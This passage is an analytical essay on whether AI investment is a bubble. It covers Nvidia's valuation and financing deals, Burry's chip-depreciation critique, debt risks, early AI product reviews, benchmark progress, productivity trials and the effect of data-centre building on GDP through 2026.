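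The resignation had little to do with demand for AI, but it showed how much investors had staked on one company. Sur puts Nvidia's weight in the S&P 500 at about 8%, so a 41% fall in Nvidia's shares would by itself lower the index by more than 3%. According to *Demasiado grande para caer* (Andrés, 2026), President Trump telephoned the board to ask for Huang's return, and people in Washington and on Wall Street began to call Nvidia "too big to fail". Trump's call was not a promise of money, but investors who expect the government to rescue a company may pay more for its shares than its profits justify.

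### Burry's case against Nvidia

Burry had a financial interest in the argument. In November 2025, his fund bought options on Nvidia and the software company Palantir that gain value when the shares fall. Soon afterwards, he closed the fund to outside money and made his case in a newsletter.

He doubts that Nvidia's chips last as long as the company suggests. Their lifespan affects share prices because it affects the profits that Nvidia's customers report. Suppose a company buys $100 billion of chips and earns $50 billion a year before depreciation. If it spreads the cost over six years, it reports about $33 billion of annual profit. If the chips last only three years, its true profit is about $17 billion, and investors who think they are paying 25 times earnings are paying 50 times.

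Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, replied that the company's software, CUDA, keeps its chips efficient for a long time. Huang added in September 2026 that customers were still using even the oldest ones, according to Estrategias de Inversión's *Jensen Huang desmiente las estimaciones sobre la vida útil de sus GPUs* (2026). That is evidence against very short lifetimes, but an old chip may still run while earning much less than its owner expected, particularly if newer chips do the same work with less electricity. Rental prices for old chips would be better evidence than their continued use.

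Critics also object to circular financing, in which a supplier invests in its own customers. *Is AI a Boom or a Bubble?* (Carvão, 2025) describes Nvidia's commitment of $100 billion to OpenAI, which buys Nvidia's chips. Nvidia also said it would invest $10 billion in Anthropic, which agreed to buy $30 billion of computing that runs on Nvidia's chips from Microsoft's cloud service.

This could inflate a share price. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a start-up that spends all of it on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales and perhaps $6 billion of profit. If investors treat that profit as permanent and pay 20 times earnings, they add $120 billion to the chipmaker's value, even though no outside customer has paid anything. The chipmaker gains a valuable stake and a lasting customer if the start-up succeeds, but loses the sales and is left with a worthless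 stake if it fails.

Huang replied in November 2025 that Nvidia had not yet paid out any of the money and that the planned investments were a "tiny percentage" of its revenue. If so, circular deals could not explain much of its growth up to then, including the 62% rise in quarterly revenue it had just reported. His answer is less convincing for later years, when the payments would be due.

In August 2026, Nvidia went further and announced a platform for financing AI infrastructure. Burry called it a "sign of desperation", according to Estrategias de Inversión's *¿Es la plataforma de financiación de Nvidia una “señal de desesperación”?* (2026). Martín's *Nadie quiere hablar de burbuja de la IA* (2026) reported that Huang presented AI infrastructure as a new asset class for investors. Suppliers often help good customers spread a large cost, so the platform alone doesn't show that demand is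 weak. It does make Nvidia's sales depend more on investors' willingness to keep lending.

### Debt and "this time is different"

Increased borrowing has weakened Pastor's best argument against a bubble. In early 2025, the established companies leading the boom could pay for most of it from their profits. By July 2026, Alphabet had begun to spend more than it took in, according to *La burbuja de la inteligencia artificial amenaza con estallar* (Israel, 2026).

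Delays become dangerous if a company borrows to cover such a gap. Suppose a developer borrows $10 billion at 8% interest to build a data centre. Each year it waits for an electricity connection, it owes $800 million in interest and has no revenue to pay it. *Va a ser una locura* (Andrés, 2026) reports Elon Musk's warning in November 2026 that such delays would leave AI companies unable to pay their debts. When a company financed by shares fails, its shareholders lose their money, but the losses from a heavily indebted company can spread to banks and pension funds. Basco notes that the recession after the dot-com crash was relatively mild, while the one after the housing crash, which followed years of heavy mortgage lending, was catastrophic.

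A closer precedent may be the telecommunications boom of the same years, when companies borrowed heavily to lay internet cables. According to *Is AI Another Dot-Com Bubble?* (Beam, 2025), it ended in a $500 billion crash.

In July 2026, Huang answered that "this time is different". Alcolea teases him for using a phrase that people have used in every bubble. Huang argued that the whole computer industry is moving to a new kind of machine, and that shortages of chips, land, workers and energy are holding it back. The shortages are evidence against overbuilding, since the telecommunications companies laid far more cable than anyone needed at the time. But they show only that demand exceeds supply today, and some of that demand comes from developers who are spending investors' money. Huang also predicted that the chip industry would grow five- to tenfold in ten years, or 17% to 26% a year. That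 is well below Nvidia's recent growth, so investors could be disappointed even if his optimistic forecast is right.

### What would survive a crash

A collapse in AI shares would not mean that AI was useless. People used the internet far more after 2000 than before, and railways also survived their own crash. A crash would show that investors had expected too much profit, too soon, or from the wrong companies.

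According to El Cronista, David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia Capital believes that there is a bubble in data centres, but that an oversupply of computing power would improve the profit margins of companies that buy it. Cheap capacity helped later internet companies in a similar way.

However, an AI crash might leave less behind. Cables and railway tracks stay useful for decades, so new owners could buy them cheaply and wait for customers. A data centre's buildings and power connections would last too, but its chips, which account for much of the cost, might be out of date before demand recovered.

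## Have the promised gains appeared?

Even a cheap share is a bad buy if the company's products never do what its executives promised. In 2024 Pastor checked such promises mostly by trying the products or looking closely at what companies offered, and he was often disappointed.

### Pastor's product reviews

In June 2024 Pastor spent about an hour with the first Copilot+ PCs, laptops that Microsoft promoted for their AI features. They have a neural processing unit, a part of the chip that handles AI tasks. *Microsoft Wanted to Sell Us a New Era of PCs With AI* describes how he sketched an eye in the image generator Cocreator and asked for an angry eye. The result didn't look like an eye. When he asked for a blue eye, he got a blue brushstroke. Studio Effects, a set of filters for video calls, did little that ordinary calling software could not. He had a higher opinion of Recall, which takes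 screenshots as people work and lets them search the images, but Microsoft had withdrawn it from the launch because of security problems.

Pastor liked the laptops themselves, especially their battery life, and called them the most promising in years. The day before, Xataka On had published his more hopeful article on Lenovo's Copilot+ laptops, under a headline about AI "promising" to shine as their efficiency already did.

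Pastor admitted that an hour of demonstrations is not much, but other reviewers agreed with him. Axios' *There isn't much AI in Microsoft's first AI PC* (2024), based on a week's work on one of the new machines, described decent hardware with "niche niceties" for AI. Engadget's *Microsoft's Copilot+ AI PC plan fizzled, but it still served a purpose* later reported that these computers had made up 15% of premium PCs sold in one holiday season, and that Microsoft had given no sales figures since.

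Six days before his Copilot+ review, Pastor argued in *Big Tech Is Realizing Something* that the mistakes people laughed at when ChatGPT was new now mattered, because programmers and researchers relied on it. He cited a finding that 52% of its answers to programming questions contained errors. Purdue University researchers got that figure by asking an early version of ChatGPT 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website for programmers. Pastor thought companies were learning to be careful. Apple's new image generator, for example, did not make realistic pictures, so it looked like a toy but was unlikely to embarrass anyone. He ended by suggesting that more reliable chatbots might be on the way.

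In *Apple Is Starting to Roll Out Its AI to the iPhone*, Pastor found Apple's first AI features quite limited. They included email summaries, suggested replies and photo searches in ordinary language, but not the image generator or the promised improvements to Siri. He was judging an unfinished product, available only to registered developers who had joined a waiting list.

These reviews are good evidence about what was on sale in mid-2024, but say little about what AI could do two years later.

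### The slowdown of 2025

By late 2024, some people inside the industry doubted that AI would keep improving at the same pace. Developers had relied on scaling, or training larger models on more data with more chips. According to Axios' *AI's "bigger is better" faith begins to dim* (2024), some OpenAI employees expected their next big model, Orion, to be a smaller advance than GPT-4. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

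In *New Large Generative AI Models Face Continuous Delays*, Pastor called GPT-4.5 one of the biggest disappointments in OpenAI's history and asked whether such models had reached their peak. He also pointed out that GPT-5 was late, Anthropic had said nothing about Claude 4, and Meta had postponed its largest model, Llama 4 Behemoth. Crouse (2025) reported Meta's delay on 16 May in *Meta Delays Its Next Big AI Launch*, so Pastor's undated article is probably from the same month.

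Delays in releasing models turned out to be a poor indicator of progress. Anthropic released Claude 4 on 22 May, and GPT-5 followed in August. Pastor was more accurate about methods. He wrote that scaling no longer seemed to bring the expected results, but that "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had led to significant advances. He also called AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, a major hope for 2025. Reasoning models and agents both became central to later progress.

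In September 2026, Pastor complained of the opposite problem in *Seguir el ritmo de la IA en 2026 es imposible* ("Keeping up with AI in 2026 is impossible"). He recalled that choosing a chatbot used to be easy because there was practically only ChatGPT (Pastor, 2026).

### Nadella's growth test

Pastor's article on Satya Nadella judged AI by economic growth, a much harder test than whether a laptop can draw an eye. It drew on Dwarkesh Podcast's *Satya Nadella* (2025), an interview dated 19 February 2025. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, asked what Microsoft would do with its AI if the revenue from it, then $13 billion a year, grew tenfold. Nadella replied that the first thing to look for was growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces. If AI is like the Industrial Revolution, he said, rich countries should be growing at 5% a year after inflation. He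 was not very precise, and a moment later he called 10% growth in the world economy "the real benchmark".

Nadella said rich countries were growing at about 2%, or zero after inflation, but the usual figure of about 2% is already adjusted for inflation. The 5% test is still extremely demanding. Britain would have failed it during the Industrial Revolution, since the economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley estimate that its economy grew at less than 2% a year between 1780 and 1830. Growth could therefore stay far below 5% and AI could still be very valuable. One extra percentage point of growth in the United States, whose GDP is roughly $30 trillion, is worth $300 billion a year, although AI companies would collect only part of that.

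Some of the article's gloom, including the remark about a gamble, comes from Pastor rather than Nadella. In his headline, Pastor says Nadella is sceptical because no one is making money yet, but Nadella's stated reason was that growth had not appeared. Nadella expected companies to build too many data centres, but he was cheerful about it because Microsoft would be able to rent the spare capacity at lower prices in 2027 and 2028. He did dismiss companies' habit of announcing that they had reached artificial general intelligence. His quotations in the English article differ slightly from the transcript, probably because they were translated into Spanish and back.

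Nadella expected large gains in productivity once people learned to work with AI. Pastor reported this fairly, but he attributed the lack of growth to most users not understanding how to use the tools, while Nadella put more weight on how companies organise their work. Before email and spreadsheets, Nadella recalled, a multinational made its forecasts by sending faxes and memos between offices, and the result arrived perhaps just in time for the next quarter. Then somebody emailed a spreadsheet for everyone to edit, and the process changed. He thought AI would require similar changes in sales, finance and supply chains, which would take time. He also said that companies could not give AI much authority until the law settled who was liable for its mistakes.

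Patel asked Nadella why Microsoft was investing only $80 billion and not $800 billion if growth of 10% would add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy. Nadella answered that supply and demand have to match eventually, and that he watched Microsoft's revenue from customers' use of AI to avoid building too far ahead of it.

Nadella repeated the test in 2026 in less numerical terms. *Satya Nadella's biggest AI bubble warning yet* (Angelo, 2026) reports that in January, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he challenged large companies to reinvent office work. In a passage reproduced by the website Manual do Usuário, he said that one sign of a bubble would be people talking only about technology firms. In the July interview that Babiloni covered, he told the broadcaster Fareed Zakaria that the gains had to show up in GDP, and not only in the United States.

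### What AI can do

AI's abilities have improved much faster than the economy has grown. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid human professionals to do, in fields such as design, architecture and video. Evaluators judged whether each result was at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

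The test is hard because an agent gets no credit for a project that is nearly right. Even so, with a score of 41.3%, a client would have to reject about 59 projects out of 100. The client would have to examine all 100 to find them, and the score doesn't include that work.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, records how long skilled people take over a set of tasks, most of them in software, and then finds the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. It calls this length the model's "time horizon". A model with an eight-hour horizon has an even chance of finishing a job that takes a skilled person eight hours, however long the model itself needs. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026 METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on new and harder tasks with answers that can be checked. The two figures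 are not exactly comparable because the tasks changed, but the improvement is very large.

Most forecasters underestimated AI's progress. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of predicting events, were the least accurate. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself was more optimistic than most, but he had predicted that models would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and they had reached 94% by September.

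When Pastor asked in 2025 whether large models had peaked, he was making the same mistake as most of the forecasters Todd scored, though he made no numerical forecast himself.

### What happens when people use AI at work

An AI model that passes difficult tests doesn't necessarily save people time at work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR ran a randomised trial with 16 programmers, who worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. The researchers randomly assigned each task to be done with or without access to AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it.

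The trial was small, and its participants knew their own code so well that they could learn little from an assistant. The gap between what they believed and what happened matters more, because most evidence on time saved comes from people's own estimates.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks, and described the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Programmers who had taken part in the first trial now finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster. Both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no gain. METR also thought they were probably too low, because 30% to 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI, so the trial likely missed the tasks on which AI helped most. This problem will get worse as the tools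 improve, since few people will agree to work without them.

AI's effect on whole companies was small in early 2026. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% had seen no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives used AI for an average of only an hour and a half a week. They expected it to raise productivity by a total of 1.4% over the next three years, a useful but modest gain.

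Employees report far larger gains. *La paradoja del "botsitting"* (Andrés, 2026) describes a survey for Glean, a company that sells AI tools to businesses, in which 87% of workers used AI. Three-quarters of those users said it made them more productive, saving them about 11 hours a week. But workers also spent 6.4 hours a week correcting its errors, reviewing its answers and re-explaining instructions. If the 11 hours don't already account for this time, the net saving is about 4.6 hours. Only 13% of companies reported a real increase in productivity.

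In *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu and colleagues, from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, but 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk. Some of the saved time may go into producing more hypotheses, since AI models can suggest experiments faster than people can carry them out.

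### Why faster work adds up slowly

Suppose a software team spends 10 hours on a feature: four writing code, three reviewing it, and three talking to customers and testing. If AI makes the writing ten times faster, that part takes 24 minutes and the whole job takes 6.4 hours. Writing time falls by 90%, but total time falls by only 36%. If the reviewers then need five hours instead of three because they did not write the code and don't know it well, the job takes 8.4 hours and more than half of the saving is lost. A faster AI could save at most another 24 minutes, so the team would gain more from one whose code needed less review.

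Pastor (2026), in *Lo único que hacemos es pulsar Enter* ("All we do is press Enter"), describes an engineer at an unnamed large company where Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, writes the specifications, code, tests and even the reports. The engineer says that some employees work 12 or 13 hours a day and approve changes almost too fast to understand them. Managers decided that writing code was no longer the bottleneck, so they expected more from each person. This is one pseudonymous account and may not be typical. If it is accurate, the company is producing more code, but its programmers are working longer, and nobody knows yet how many faults they have let through.

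Adoption is slow as well. In *Me equivoqué en muchas cosas, pero sobre todo en una* ("I was wrong about many things, but above all about one"), Pastor (2026) writes that Sam Altman admitted this in the summer of 2026. Altman had expected much to change far more quickly after GPT-4 came out in 2023, but he found that the economy has a lot of inertia. Nadella had told Patel something similar. A bank may need years to rewrite its procedures and decide who answers for a mistake, even though a developer can release a model to the whole world in a day.

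Computers also took years to raise productivity. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Andrés (2026), in *Los ordenadores tardaron 15 años en mejorar la productividad de las empresas*, puts the delay at 15 years and warns that AI could take longer. Counting from ChatGPT's release, a 15-year delay would last until 2037. But people could use ChatGPT on computers they already owned, which is a reason to expect a shorter wait.

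Even real gains can be hard to see in national figures. If 30% of a country's workers saved 5% of their time and used it to produce more, national productivity would rise by about 1.5%. Over three years, that is half a percentage point a year, which ordinary variation in the statistics can easily hide. If workers spent the saved time on longer breaks or unneeded reports, productivity would not rise.

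### Growth from building data centres

*Se supone que la IA está cambiando para siempre la economía* ("AI is supposedly changing the economy forever"; Prego, 2026) observed in September 2026 that GDP did not yet show any such change. Two months later, the US government estimated third-quarter growth at an annual rate of 4.3%. This looks close to Nadella's 5%, but it is one quarter's growth scaled up to a full year. Axios attributed the upward revision to consumer spending and business investment fuelled by AI construction.

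Investment of this kind counts towards GDP whether or not AI is useful. Suppose a country with a GDP of $30 trillion raises its spending on data centres from $400 billion to $700 billion in a year. The extra $300 billion is 1% of GDP. If $180 billion of that goes on imported chips, statisticians subtract it, because GDP covers only what the country produces. The remaining $120 billion adds 0.4% to GDP, even if the data centres are not yet running. If spending stays at $700 billion the next year, it adds nothing to growth, and if companies cut it, growth falls. Nadella had this in mind when he said that growth could not come only from the supply side.

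Productivity is a better guide because it compares output with the hours people worked. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before. That is about the average since 1947 and at the low end of the range over the previous two years, so productivity growth had not sped up while AI was improving quickly. Growth might have been lower without AI, but the national figure does not isolate AI's effect. If Americans' total working hours grow by 0.5% a year, economic growth of 5% would require productivity to rise by about 4.5% a year, more than twice the current rate.

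Productivity in the industries that buy AI would be more revealing. If insurers, hospitals and shops began to produce noticeably more per hour, and still did so after the data-centre construction boom slowed, it would be much harder to attribute the growth to that boom.
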